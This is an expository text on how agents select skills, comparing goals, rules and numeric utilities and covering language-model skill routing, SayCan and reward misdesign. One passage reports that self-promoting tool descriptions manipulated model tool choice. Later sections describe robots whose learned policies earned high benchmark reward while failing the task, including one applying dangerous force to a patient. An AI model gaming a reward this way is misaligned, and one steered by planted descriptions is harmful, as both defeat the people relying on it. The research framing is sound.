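The researchers had expected goals to be easier. In the main study, however, participants often included facts that were true only partway through the video, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot later puts it down. They were describing the steps of the task, which they could express in the grid of rewards but not in a goal. When new videos made it clear which facts had stopped being true, the advantage of rewards disappeared. The low score for goals therefore probably reflects how the study presented them more than any general difficulty in stating a goal.

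The marking also favoured rewards. Rani and colleagues counted a reward as correct if it allowed the desired behaviour, even if it also allowed other behaviour, but they counted an incomplete goal as wrong. Under their definitions, a grid full of zeros would be correct for any video, for the same reason as in their first proposition. The marking doesn't explain the whole difference in the main study, because without the underspecified rewards the figure for rewards falls from 47% to 38%, which is still about twice the figure for goals.

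In the prediction test, participants saw a goal or a reward and chose which of three videos matched it. They gave 45 answers for each and were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards, a difference of one answer.

Participants rated writing rewards as more mentally demanding than writing goals (12.7 versus 9.4 out of 20) and took 81% longer to do it. Of the 15 who wrote both, 13 found goals easier and 11 found them more intuitive. Those who only made predictions also strongly preferred goals, although their times and ratings of mental demand did not differ significantly between goals and rewards. People's preference for goals therefore does not reliably indicate how accurately they can use them.

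Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Nothing in their tasks happened by chance, the agents couldn't get stuck in loops, and there were so few facts that participants could consider every one. Participants also had to reproduce behaviour they had just watched. The study didn't test rules or ask anyone to make trade-offs, such as how much extra risk or discomfort a passenger would accept for a faster trip.

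None of these comparisons tested goals, rules and numbers on the same task with the same amount of tuning, so the table below draws on separate pieces of evidence, some from earlier sections.

| | Goals | Rules | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-offs | A yes-or-no goal allows none, so delivering nine of ten packages counts as failure | A strict order puts a tiny gain in safety above an hour's delay | A weight can set any exchange rate, but strict priority over continuous quantities needs a second number |
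| Explanation | People predicted behaviour correctly 93% of the time | A programmer can trace which rules matched and which one won | People predicted behaviour from small grids of rewards 91% of the time, but a learned value such as 11.8 gives no reasons |
| Guarantees | A completed skill achieves its goal if its effects are described correctly and nothing interferes | A forbidden skill never runs, if the rule's conditions are right | In ACT-R, a low utility makes an action rarer but doesn't rule it out |
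| Effort to write | Novices wrote goals faster than rewards and found it less demanding | The simulated animal's plan needed 26 thresholds | The best network for the same animal needed 264 weights |
| Ease of learning | Icarus can learn a reusable skill from one solved problem | Soar can store a new rule after one impasse, but its numbers can't overturn a bad ranking | Experience can correct the values, but the flat freeway agent was still behind after 250,000 steps |

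## How language-model agents choose skills

Every agent described so far needed someone to write its goals, rules or features in a form a program could compute with. An agent built on a large language model can choose skills from descriptions in ordinary English. Each skill is usually a folder of text with a name, a short description and longer instructions. According to Anthropic, the AI company that introduced this format, the agent copies the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt at startup, before the user's request. If the model judges a skill relevant, it opens the full file and follows the instructions.

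Anthropic's *Why use Skills* includes a sample description of a skill that handles PDF files. The description contains a list of what the skill does, such as extracting tables and filling in forms, and an instruction to use it when the user mentions PDFs. If someone asks for the table on page 4 of a report, the model writes a command to open that skill, without having to calculate a utility.

The descriptions of thousands of skills would take up too much of the prompt, so agents with large libraries often retrieve a shortlist first. An embedding model converts the request and each description into lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the system keeps the skills whose lists are closest to the request's. In the systems that *SkillRouter* (2026) studies, a second model then reorders the shortlist. *The Router Within* (2026) proposes ranking skills using the internal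 computations of the agent's own language model instead. The paper notes that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex still put every description in the prompt.

### What a description has in common with rules, goals and numbers

A skill description such as "Use when the user mentions PDFs" resembles the condition of a rule. A production system would match it only if the request contained the right word, whereas a language model can also apply it to "the attached scan". But the model can also fail to use the skill when the condition plainly holds. Similarly, a warning in the description, such as "never use on signed contracts", may not stop the model from using the skill, whereas a prohibition in Soar removes the skill from consideration. A designer who needs such a limit in a language-model agent has to enforce it outside the model, as a shield does.

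The user's request works like a goal, and the list of what the skill does works like the effects that means-ends analysis searches. In Icarus, an accurate list of effects can guarantee that a completed skill achieves its goal, but a phrase like "extracts tables" is too vague to guarantee this.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so it also assigns one to naming the PDF skill. That probability reflects how well the name continues the text, not how much future reward the skill is likely to bring. Similarity measures closeness of meaning, so a skill that always fails can still have a similarity of 0.9. Retrieval also makes permission harder to distinguish from preference, because a skill left off the shortlist can't run even though no rule forbids it.

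### How selection by description fails

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, gave agents 82 tasks and the skills needed for them, then added irrelevant skills to the library. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, the share of needed skills that the agents opened fell from 73.6% to 27.4%. The share of runs in which they opened no skills rose from 9.3% to 51.6%, while they seldom opened the wrong skill.

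The models could still recognise most of the needed skills, picking 73.9% of them when asked only to select from the same list, without doing the task. The length of the list wasn't the main problem either. On a subset of ten tasks, the models opened 63.9% of the needed skills, up from 18.6%, when filler of about the same length replaced the irrelevant entries.

Icarus and Soar make the agent compare its permitted skills at every choice point, whereas a language-model agent has to recognize on its own, mid-task, that it has a choice to make. Adding a separate selection step before the task restored much of the performance the agents had lost. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, this step raised the share of tasks solved within three attempts from 38.6% to 51.6%.

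*Skill++* (2026) describes a different failure, in a library that grew from 27 to 731 skills. Many new skills resembled old ones, and the model had to select a fixed number of skills. It had matched 115 requests correctly when the needed skills first became available, but 62 of these later failed. Sometimes a similar new skill replaced the right one, and sometimes new skills took up all the places. By the end, the model selected every needed skill for only 36.4% of requests. Rewriting each new skill's description to explain what it didn't cover and how it differed from the most similar older skill raised this to 76.3%. The average improvement across five models was smaller, at 23 percentage points.

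Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, likewise found that the similarity between skills matters as well as their number. Accuracy held steady until the library reached a certain size, then dropped sharply. Choosing a category first and then a skill within it helped.

Descriptions can also mislead models. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two identical tools but added a sentence to one tool's description saying that it was the most effective and should be used whenever possible. GPT-4.1 correctly used the advertised tool in 78.3% of cases and the other in 10.5%. Even with identical descriptions, it used the first tool listed in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Because the tools were the same, these results show how the model broke ties. They don't show that it would choose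 a tool with a boastful description over a better tool, and GPT-4.1 is now an old model.

More recent models still vary widely in how often they open the relevant skill. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Skill-Use* that GPT-5.5 did so in about 97% of runs in both Claude Code and Codex. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 32% of runs in Claude Code and 65% in Codex, so the program around the model can matter as much as the skill's description.

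Even a relevant skill may not help. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) examined 125 failures caused by skills and found only two in which the skill didn't apply to the task. In 86, a skill on the right topic led the agent to get part of the task wrong or leave it out, often because the agent treated the skill's defaults or examples as requirements. In one spreadsheet task, the agent entered a plain ratio where the task called for a percentage, an error that a better match between the request and the skill's description would not have prevented.

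### SayCan multiplies relevance by the chance of success

Robots made the gap between relevance and success obvious early on. A language model might sensibly suggest vacuuming up a spill to a robot that has no vacuum cleaner. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, addressed this with SayCan, a system for a mobile robot with one arm in an office kitchen. It gives each skill the score

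score = P(useful next step, given the instruction) × P(succeeds, given the current state)

SayCan scores each skill by multiplying two probabilities. The first is the probability that a language model assigns to the skill's description as the next line of the plan. SayCan calculates this instead of letting the model write a plan freely. The second is a learned value, of the kind that Icarus estimates for its skills. Because the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, without discounting, this value is the probability that the skill will succeed, as with a yes-or-no goal. The robot runs the skill with the highest product, then SayCan adds that skill to the plan and scores the skills again, until "done" has the highest product.

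Suppose someone tells the robot, "I spilled my drink, can you help?", and there is no sponge in view. The probabilities here are invented.

| Skill | Useful next step | Succeeds now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | **0.60** | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | **0.27** |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

Picking up the sponge is the most relevant skill, but it ranks last because the robot can't do it yet. Once the sponge is in view, the skill's chance of success might rise to 0.85. If the other numbers stay the same, its product becomes 0.51 and the robot picks up the sponge.

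The product resembles the PG in ACT-R's older utility, with relevance in place of the goal's value, but no cost is subtracted. Ahn and colleagues assume that a failed skill makes no progress, so dropping a sponge and smashing a glass jug both count as zero. Suppose fetching water in the jug has a relevance of 0.8 and a 70% chance of success, while fetching a plastic bottle has a relevance of 0.6 and a 90% chance. The jug scores 0.56 and the bottle 0.54, so the agent chooses the jug, despite a 30% chance of failure that could leave glass on the floor.

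Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions. Human raters judged its plans correct for 84% of them, compared with 67% when it used only the language model's probabilities. The improvement was largest on 11 instructions that depended on the state of the robot and its surroundings, where the success rate rose from 18% (two instructions) to 64% (seven). On 15 instructions that spelled out the task in structured language, both versions scored 93%. These results are consistent with the value supplying information about the scene that the language model lacked. Incorrect values caused 35% of SayCan's errors. The robot successfully carried out 74% of the instructions, fewer than it planned correctly, because a correct plan can still fail in execution.

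### What replaced the product

SayCan's language model did not receive images from the robot's camera, so the system needed a separate number to account for the scene. Later planners can take images as input. One example is PaLM-E, which *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025) lists alongside SayCan. In a common design now, a vision-language model writes the subtasks and a second model, trained on robot data, turns each one into movements. The planner in *VP-VLA* (2026) breaks an instruction into an ordered list of subtasks, then uses images and the state of the gripper to determine when to start the next one.

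These designs usually have no separate score for whether a skill can succeed. In *Learning Affordances at Inference-Time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), the planner receives examples of commands the robot can follow, but no information about when each command is feasible. In *Afford-VLA* (2026), the action model itself generates the regions where the robot should touch or grasp things. Such systems can use details of a scene that SayCan's value might not reflect. But if the robot attempts something impossible, an engineer can no longer read separate relevance and feasibility scores to see which was wrong.

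### Learned scores for skills and memories

*GraSP* (2026) points out that when software agents retrieve skills by similarity, they often select ones that fit the topic but not the current state. To correct this, it takes into account how often each skill appeared in past successes. Other systems from 2026 keep a score for each stored item and update it from results.

The agent in *MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores its memories of past tasks. A memory can serve as a skill when it records a procedure that the agent can follow again. The agent first filters out memories that aren't similar enough to the new task, then ranks the rest by a mixture of similarity and a learned value Q. After the task, it moves the Q of each memory it used towards the reward. Newer versions of ACT-R use the same form of update.

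*SELM* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies numeric utility to written skills. Its agent considers skills from the task's category and a general category, and puts the three with the highest scores into the model's context. It then retires skills whose utility falls below a threshold.

*MemQ* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to memories that help indirectly. If the agent used memory A while creating memory B, and B later helps with a task, the scores of both can rise. The weight of the update shrinks with each step back. For example, with a discount of 0.9 and a decay of 0.5, A's update has 0.45 times the weight of B's. A new memory starts with the average score of the memories used to create it.

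| | Score | Update | Test | Similarity or relevance alone | With learned scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | (1 − λ) × similarity + λQ, best at λ = 0.5 | Q ← Q + α(r − Q) | New tasks from three benchmarks | 76.5% | 79.4% |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.4 × relevance + 0.6u | u ← 0.6u + 0.4 × average reward | SpreadsheetBench | 49.2% | 56.5% |
| Liao and colleagues | wₛ × similarity + w_q × Q | Moves Q towards r + γQ(new memory), and passes part of the error back | New tasks from five benchmarks | 51.4% | 56.2% |

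Suppose two spreadsheet skills are candidates for the last place in Hu and colleagues' system. The first has a relevance of 0.8 and a utility of 0.3, so it scores 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.50. The second has a relevance of 0.7 and a utility of 0.6, so it scores 0.28 + 0.36 = 0.64 and gets the place. If the average reward on the next batch of tasks is only 0.2, the second skill's utility falls to 0.44 and its score to 0.54, which is still enough to keep the place. After another batch like that, its score is 0.49 and the first skill replaces it, without anyone having to edit a description.

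The gains are modest, and some of them have other causes. Hu and colleagues' comparison best isolates the effect of utility because they changed only its weight. In the same experiment, testing each library update on separate tasks affected accuracy more than ranking skills by utility did. Removing that test cut accuracy from 56.5% to 42.5%, below the 44.3% that the model achieved with no skills.

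The agents in the other two systems also store experience differently from the similarity-based agent. MemP is a fairer comparison because it stores procedures, as they do, but has no learned values. Zhang and colleagues' method beats MemP by 2.8 points on average, and Liao and colleagues' method beats it by 2.5.

On a programming benchmark, Liao and colleagues' agent solved 51.4% of new tasks when it ranked memories by both similarity and Q, compared with 45.7% using only Q and 42.9% using only similarity. This gain looks more impressive than it is, because an ordinary similarity-based agent solved 50.5% of the same tasks, less than one point below the full method. MemRL solved 45.7%. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, where past procedures are less useful, Liao and colleagues' method led the best alternative by less than one point each time.

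### What an explicit score adds and what it leaves out

A score lets the user inspect one reason for a choice. A user of Hu and colleagues' system can list its skills (at most 30), sort them by utility and examine the lowest-scoring ones. They can also change the balance between relevance and past success by editing a single weight. Changing which skills an agent chooses by editing their descriptions is less predictable, because a sentence that makes one skill more prominent can divert requests from another.

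In language-model agents, the score determines only which texts the model reads, and the model can ignore them or apply them badly. In Icarus, by contrast, the highest number determines what the agent does. Hu and colleagues' update gives every retrieved skill the same credit for a success, including any that the model ignored. *SkillMAS* (2026) is stricter and gives positive credit only to skills that the agent used, according to the run's record, but this still doesn't prove that the skill caused the success.

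A single number also averages over situations that the model could distinguish. Suppose an invoice skill succeeds 90% of the time on ordinary spreadsheets and 10% of the time on those with merged cells. If four in five tasks are ordinary, its utility settles at about 0.74, which is lower than its success rate on ordinary spreadsheets and far higher than its success rate on those with merged cells. A model that read the skill's instructions might detect that they assume one value per cell. SkillMAS keeps a separate utility for each type of task, which helps here only if it treats spreadsheets with merged cells as a separate type.

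Similarity supplies some of the missing context. This may be why Zhang and colleagues got their best results when they weighted similarity and Q equally, and why their agent's performance was unstable when it relied on Q alone. But similarity and Q both rate each item separately, and *Skill Is Not Document* (2026) points out that skills can each be relevant to a request and still not work together. For example, one skill might convert every date to American format while another expects European dates. Both could have high scores from tasks in which the agent used only one of them.

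## Ways a skill's utility can be wrong

An agent can run its highest-scoring skill on every cycle and still behave badly, because the scores themselves may be wrong. Errors can enter at several points between what the user wants and the number that the agent compares. The freeway car could suffer from any of these:

| Source of error | Example on the freeway | Does more training help? |
|---|---|---|
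| A feature is missing | Nothing in the reward depends on how hard the car brakes | No |
| The weights are wrong | A few seconds saved outweigh a collision | No |
| Reward goes to a means | The car earns reward for being in the passing lane, so it stays there after passing | No |
| The estimate is inaccurate | A few lucky lane changes make moving right look better than it is | Usually |
| Scores use different scales | Overtaking scores up to 1,000 and braking up to 1, because two teams trained them | No |

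When the reward is wrong, more training can make an agent behave worse, because it brings the agent closer to whatever behaviour earns the most reward.

### Features that are missing or counted twice

If a reward leaves out a feature, the agent treats every level of that feature as equally good. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, use passenger comfort as an example. A car that earns reward for progress and loses none for discomfort may learn to accelerate and brake violently. The omission matters only because the car's choices affect comfort. Leaving out something those choices don't affect, such as the colour of the car ahead, would do no harm.

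A feature can also be missing only from the formula that estimates a skill's value. For example, the freeway program's estimates for changing lanes left out neighbouring traffic. The programmer can fix this by adding the measurement and training the car again. Adding a measurement of comfort wouldn't help, because the car would still lose no reward by braking hard.

A feature included in the utility may still measure the wrong thing. An obvious measure of progress is the fraction of the route the car has covered. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both average 0.5 on this measure, but most passengers would rather have a trip cancelled than be left halfway.

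Features can overlap, too. If a reward has one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, it counts damage to the car twice but harm to a pedestrian only once. This gives damage to the car more weight, relative to harm to people, than the designer intended.

### How much progress outweighs a crash

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of the reward functions in detail. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashes a higher total.

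One of the seven came with CARLA, a driving simulator that Dosovitskiy and colleagues published in 2017. The car earns 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each kilometre per hour of speed it gains. It loses 0.00002 if a collision damages it completely and 2 if it ends up entirely in the other lane. On a one-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 kilometres per hour and crashes halfway therefore gets

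500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 = 501

A parked car scores 0. The car loses about 2 points in the crash, nearly all of them for leaving the lane, and regains them with two metres of progress.

Despite the ranking of the two trips, a car trained on this reward scores higher by arriving safely than by crashing, because completing the route earns 1,003. The weights matter when a safe arrival is uncertain. Knox and colleagues tested this by calculating how likely a crash would have to be before staying parked became the better choice.

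Their calculation uses a 2018 reward function by Isele and colleagues for cars crossing an intersection. The car loses 0.01 on every 0.2-second step, loses 10 for a collision, and gains 1 for getting across.

| Trip | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses in 4 seconds | 1 − 20 × 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Waits until the 20-second limit | −100 × 0.01 | −1 |
| Crashes after 2 seconds | −10 − 10 × 0.01 | −10.1 |

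Here waiting does beat crashing. If p is the probability of getting across safely, setting off and waiting are equally good when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 0.835. The car would therefore set off even with a 16% chance of a crash. To make it wait whenever the risk exceeds one in 10,000, the designer would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 18,000.

Under all nine reward functions, a car would score higher by driving than by staying parked, even if it crashed as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 do by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The calculations also rest on assumed speeds and route lengths and leave out discounting, which nearly all the projects used in training. But the gap is so large that more careful assumptions would be unlikely to close it.

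A practical reason to keep the penalty low is that a car that is still learning crashes often, and under a heavy penalty it may correctly learn that it shouldn't drive at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better driving policy, or with a light penalty that rises to its proper weight as the car improves. Even then, the software can still shrink the penalty. In the slides for *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox warns about clipping, which limits rewards to a fixed range. If that range is −1 to 1, a penalty of 1,000,000 for a collision becomes the same size as a reward of 1 for arriving.

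Designers could make weights easier to check by putting every feature in the same unit. Knox and colleagues propose money, and point out that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. At that figure, an extra one-in-a-million risk of death costs $11.60. If an hour of the passenger's time is worth $20, the car should accept the risk to save 40 minutes but not to save 30. People may object to either figure, but both are stated openly.

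The problem seems to have persisted. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found too little emphasis on designing rewards for autonomous driving. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) gives designers a way to measure how closely a reward function's ranking of trajectories matches a person's. This measure extends the comparison between crashing and staying parked to many more cases, but it is only as reliable as the preferences people state.

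### Tuning rewards by trial and error

All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a car, watched it drive, changed the weights and trained it again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied how well this works.

The experiment used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function for this task assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

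The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by the agents' true scores. They then changed the discount rate from 0.99 to 0.8 and repeated the process. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical order. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. A designer who tunes weights until the agent behaves well is therefore partly fitting them to one learning algorithm and its settings, and the weights may fail when someone improves the algorithm.

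Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to train the best agent they could. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of their final reward functions gave the right policy the highest score. Only 47% did so in every layout, including those with food and water in opposite corners. Of the 22 people who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had rejected one that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

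The main cause of the invalid rewards was that participants misunderstood what a reward is. Most (83%) ranked the four conditions from best to worst and gave each a number to match, and few considered how the numbers would add up over time. One participant chose 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. These numbers rank the conditions sensibly, but the best policy under them is to stand at the water and drink forever.

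If the food is nine steps away, the agent has a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of reaching it before becoming thirsty. Even if it does, it earns about 2.7 on the way and 10 while eating, then loses 9 walking back thirsty, for a total of about 3.7 over 28 steps. Staying at the water for those 28 steps would earn 8.4.

This was one artificial task, and the participants had only an hour. However, it was far simpler than driving, because they had only four numbers to choose and they all knew the true score. The available algorithms could have learned directly from that score, yet 97% of the participants added rewards of their own.

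### Rewards that language models write

Language models can now do the tuning. In systems such as Eureka, a model writes several reward functions as code, a program trains an agent on each, and the model revises the most successful one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods on simulated robots. The resulting rewards typically lead to far higher benchmark scores than rewards written by people. The process still resembles manual tuning, because most of the rewards are weighted sums and later rounds mostly adjust the weights. Of the 30 design choices the researchers tested, only four clearly helped.

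A robot could score well on the benchmark without doing the task as intended. Of 67 learned policies for a humanoid robot, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Some flailed wildly. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place. These scored about as well, so the fault lay in the benchmark's reward and not just in the learning process.

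Another policy controlled a care robot that scratches a patient's itch. The policy scored well on the benchmark's reward, but the robot at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. A person or model judging the robot from video could easily miss this, because force is hard to see. Human ratings of whether the robot had completed its task correlated well with benchmark scores for simple manipulation (0.78), but poorly for the care tasks (0.36) and the humanoid (0.26).

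Only two people rated the videos, both of them researchers on the project, so the ratings are weak evidence of how people in general would judge natural movement. The measured force and the hand-written policies don't depend on anyone's taste.

*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) estimates how common such failures are. Across 20 tasks for robot hands, 10.4% of the reward functions from Eureka and 4.7% of those from another system, URDP, led agents to earn high reward while failing the task. Another 21.2% and 12.6%, respectively, gave agents no useful guidance, which is less dangerous because a robot that learns nothing is easy to spot. These figures come from researchers promoting a rival method and would probably differ for other tasks.

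### Means rewarded as ends

The agent that drank for ever earned reward for drinking, which matters in that task only because it allows the agent to eat. In chess, a designer can easily avoid the equivalent mistake, as Van Roy (2025) explains in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*. The designer can give 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position, so protecting the queen matters only as far as it helps to win.

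Knox and colleagues found that at least 13 of the 19 driving publications they reviewed rewarded particular ways of driving well, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for lane changes also discourages a car from moving away from a driver who is swerving.

One might expect a small reward for a useful step to do little harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that it can produce the worst possible behaviour. Their example has three states, which a taxi can illustrate:

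- Waiting at the rank earns 0 per step, and on each step there is a 1% chance that a passenger gets in.
- Having a passenger aboard earns −1 per step, for fuel. The taxi can deliver the passenger on the next step or keep driving around.
- Delivering the passenger earns 100, after which the taxi returns to the rank.

A taxi that always delivers its passengers waits 100 steps on average, then spends one step with the passenger aboard and one on the delivery. It earns 99 over 102 steps. Suppose the designer replaces the −1 with a reward of 5 for having a passenger aboard, because that brings the taxi closer to a fare.

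| Policy | True average reward per step | Average with the designer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the passenger | 99/102 = **0.97** | 105/102 = 1.03 |
| Drive the passenger around for ever | −1 | **5** |

Under the designer's reward, the taxi should never let the passenger out. Delivery earns 20 times as much as a step with the passenger aboard, but another long wait follows. The same is true whenever the reward for having a passenger aboard is more than 100/101, or about 0.99, which is less than 1% of the fare.

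The reward of 5 traps the taxi only when the average wait for a passenger is longer than 19 steps. If passengers came every 10 steps, delivering them would average 105/12, or 8.75, per step, so the reward would do no harm.

The theorem is about mixtures of reward and value. Let r be the true reward and V the long-run value of being in each state, measured relative to the best achievable average. Marklund and colleagues say that a reward function r̂ conflates the two to degree β if, apart from a change of scale and the addition of a constant,

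r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

where β is greater than 0 and at most 1. They prove that for any fixed minimum β, however small, every policy that maximises the average of r̂ earns a true average of −1, provided that the final reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the waiting state is small enough. Their proof uses a final reward above 9/β² and a chance below β/3. For β = 0.1, that means a fare above 900 and a chance below about 3.3%.

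Those bounds are sufficient but not necessary, and the taxi gets stuck well outside them. The value of having a passenger aboard is about 97 higher than that of waiting at the rank. With β = 0.03, the reward for having a passenger aboard becomes 0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 97, or about 1.9. This is above the threshold of 0.99, so the taxi gets stuck even when value makes up only 3% of the mixture.

The theorem covers only this three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever an agent can't often return to high-reward states but can easily stay in a state with high value and low reward. They leave a general proof to future work.

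The theorem also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward, whereas most agents described so far discount future rewards. With a discount rate of 0.9, keeping the passenger is worth 50 and delivering is worth about 102, so the taxi delivers. At 0.99, keeping the passenger is worth 500 and delivering about 203, so the taxi keeps the passenger. Only the more farsighted agent falls into this trap, but shortsightedness causes other problems.

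Rewards learned from people's comparisons are prone to the same mistake. Someone comparing two short clips of the taxi will probably prefer the one where a passenger gets in, because a fare should follow. The usual Bradley–Terry method treats that preference as evidence about the rewards within the clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose by anticipated value and compare single steps from the same state, the learned reward is the value plus a constant. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

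Van Roy describes a case from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. Researchers learned a reward function from people's choices between clips and trained an agent on it. The agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

Even when the reward is exactly right, random errors in the learned estimates can make the agent overestimate the skill it chooses. Suppose four skills are each worth 10, and each estimate has a random error from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Every estimate is right on average, but the agent runs the skill with the highest estimate, which usually has a positive error. The highest of four such errors averages about 1.03, so the chosen skill looks worth about 11.03 on average. With ten skills, that rises to about 11.54. Doubling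 the size of the errors doubles the excess.

The excess can change the ranking because it varies with the number of options. Suppose one exit leads to a junction with ten equally good skills and a second leads to a road with only one. With a discount rate of 0.9, the first exit's estimated value is too high by 0.9 × 1.54, or about 1.4. The car may take it even if the second exit is worth a point more.

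The excess can also build up during learning, because SHARSHA learns each estimate partly from the next one. If the agent always takes the option with the highest estimate, that next estimate tends to be too high, and the error passes back to the estimates for earlier choices. With four equally good options at every step and fresh errors of the same size each time, the excess would approach 0.9 × 1.03 / (1 − 0.9), or about 9.3. In practice, the errors shrink as the agent gains experience. The agent also keeps running the skills it overrates, which gives it evidence to correct those estimates.

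A double estimator reduces the overestimate by using different estimates to choose a skill and to score it. The agent keeps two sets of estimates, A and B, learned from different experience. It finds the skill with the highest value in A but scores that skill by its value in B, so an error that raised the skill's value in A does not affect its score. Hado van Hasselt applied this idea to reinforcement learning in 2010 as double Q-learning.

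The drawback is that each set learns from only half the experience, which makes its typical error √2 (about 1.41) times as large. The table compares the two methods for a choice between two skills, first when they are equally good and then when one is better by one point.

| | Both worth 10 | Worth 11 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the best skill | 10 | 11 |
| Average winning score, single estimate | 10.56 | 11.20 |
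| Average score, double estimator | 10 | 10.69 |
| Chance of picking the better skill, single estimate | – | 76% |
| Chance of picking the better skill, set A alone | – | 69% |

When the skills are equal, the double estimator removes the error. When they differ, its score is too low on average, because the skill with the higher estimate in A is sometimes the worse one, and B's estimate of that skill is unbiased. In this example, its average error of 0.31 is larger than the single estimate's 0.20. An agent can avoid some of this error by averaging A and B when it decides which skill to run, and separating them only when it learns. Double estimators are most useful when there are many similar options and little data about each.

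Designers face the same bias when they pick the best of several candidates. Eureka can train agents on eight reward functions and keep the one with the best result. If all eight are equally good and each gets one noisy test, the winner's result is too high by about 1.42 standard deviations on average. Testing the winner again, as Bryson did with the simulated animal's thresholds, gives an unbiased estimate.

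### Scores from skills trained separately

Skills have comparable values when they learn together from one reward function, but not when a designer takes them from different projects. Knox and colleagues examined reward functions that give a successful trip 0.8 (Isele and colleagues), 1,003 (CARLA) and 36,000 (Liang and colleagues, 2018). A car that compared skills on these unadjusted scores would nearly always run the one from Liang and colleagues, even if that skill suited the situation badly.

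The discount rate and the length of a step also change the scale. A reward of 1 on every step is worth 10 at a discount rate of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. A skill that earns 1 every 0.1 seconds collects four times as much in the same time as one that earns 1 every 0.4 seconds.

Even adding a constant to every reward can change an agent's choices if the task can end at different times, according to Knox's slides, though it doesn't in a task that never ends. In the intersection example, adding 1 to every reward raises the total for crossing in 20 steps from 0.8 to 20.8 and the total for waiting for 100 steps from −1 to 99, so the car would choose to wait.

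Rescaling each skill's scores to run from 0 to 1 doesn't make them comparable, because a perfect parking manoeuvre and a perfect emergency stop would both score 1. SayCan's probabilities of success mean the same thing for every skill, but they don't reflect how important each success is. A more reliable method is to run all the skills under one reward function, with the same discount rate and step length, and relearn their values. This requires more driving, but the skills themselves don't have to change.

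### Which errors goals and rules share

Goals and rules can leave things out as easily as rewards can. A goal of being at the airport by noon doesn't rule out driving along the hard shoulder. A rule for moving left when the lane is clear may lack an exception for a fast motorcycle. These omissions are easier to find than a missing feature in a learned value, because someone can read the goal or rule and think of a counterexample. But reading doesn't guarantee that they will find the omission, as the mistakes made by participants in Rani and colleagues' study showed.

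A designer can also specify a means as the goal. If the taxi's goal is to keep a passenger aboard, it will never deliver anyone. Means-ends analysis avoids this when the designer states only the final goal, because the agent drops each subgoal once it has served its purpose. A reward function has no such mechanism, so it keeps rewarding a means unless the designer cancels that reward, for example with potential-based shaping.

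Only numeric systems can have wrong weights, but a strict order of goals or rules also settles trade-offs. It always favors the higher-ranked one, however much the lower-ranked one suffers, and this may be as far from what the passenger wants as a badly chosen weight. Mismatched scales can affect any system that ranks things numerically, including rule-based ones. If one programmer sets saliences from 1 to 10 and another from 1 to 1,000, most of the second programmer's rules will take priority when their programs are merged. Purely symbolic preferences avoid this problem because they have no scale, though they can still conflict.

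Choosing skills by yes-or-no goals also favours those with errors in their descriptions. Suppose none of ten skills can achieve a goal, and each has a 5% chance of a faulty description that lists the goal among its effects. The chance that at least one description has this error is about 40%, and an agent that searches the descriptions will pick a skill because of the error. The problem is more common with numeric utilities, since nearly every learned estimate has some error.

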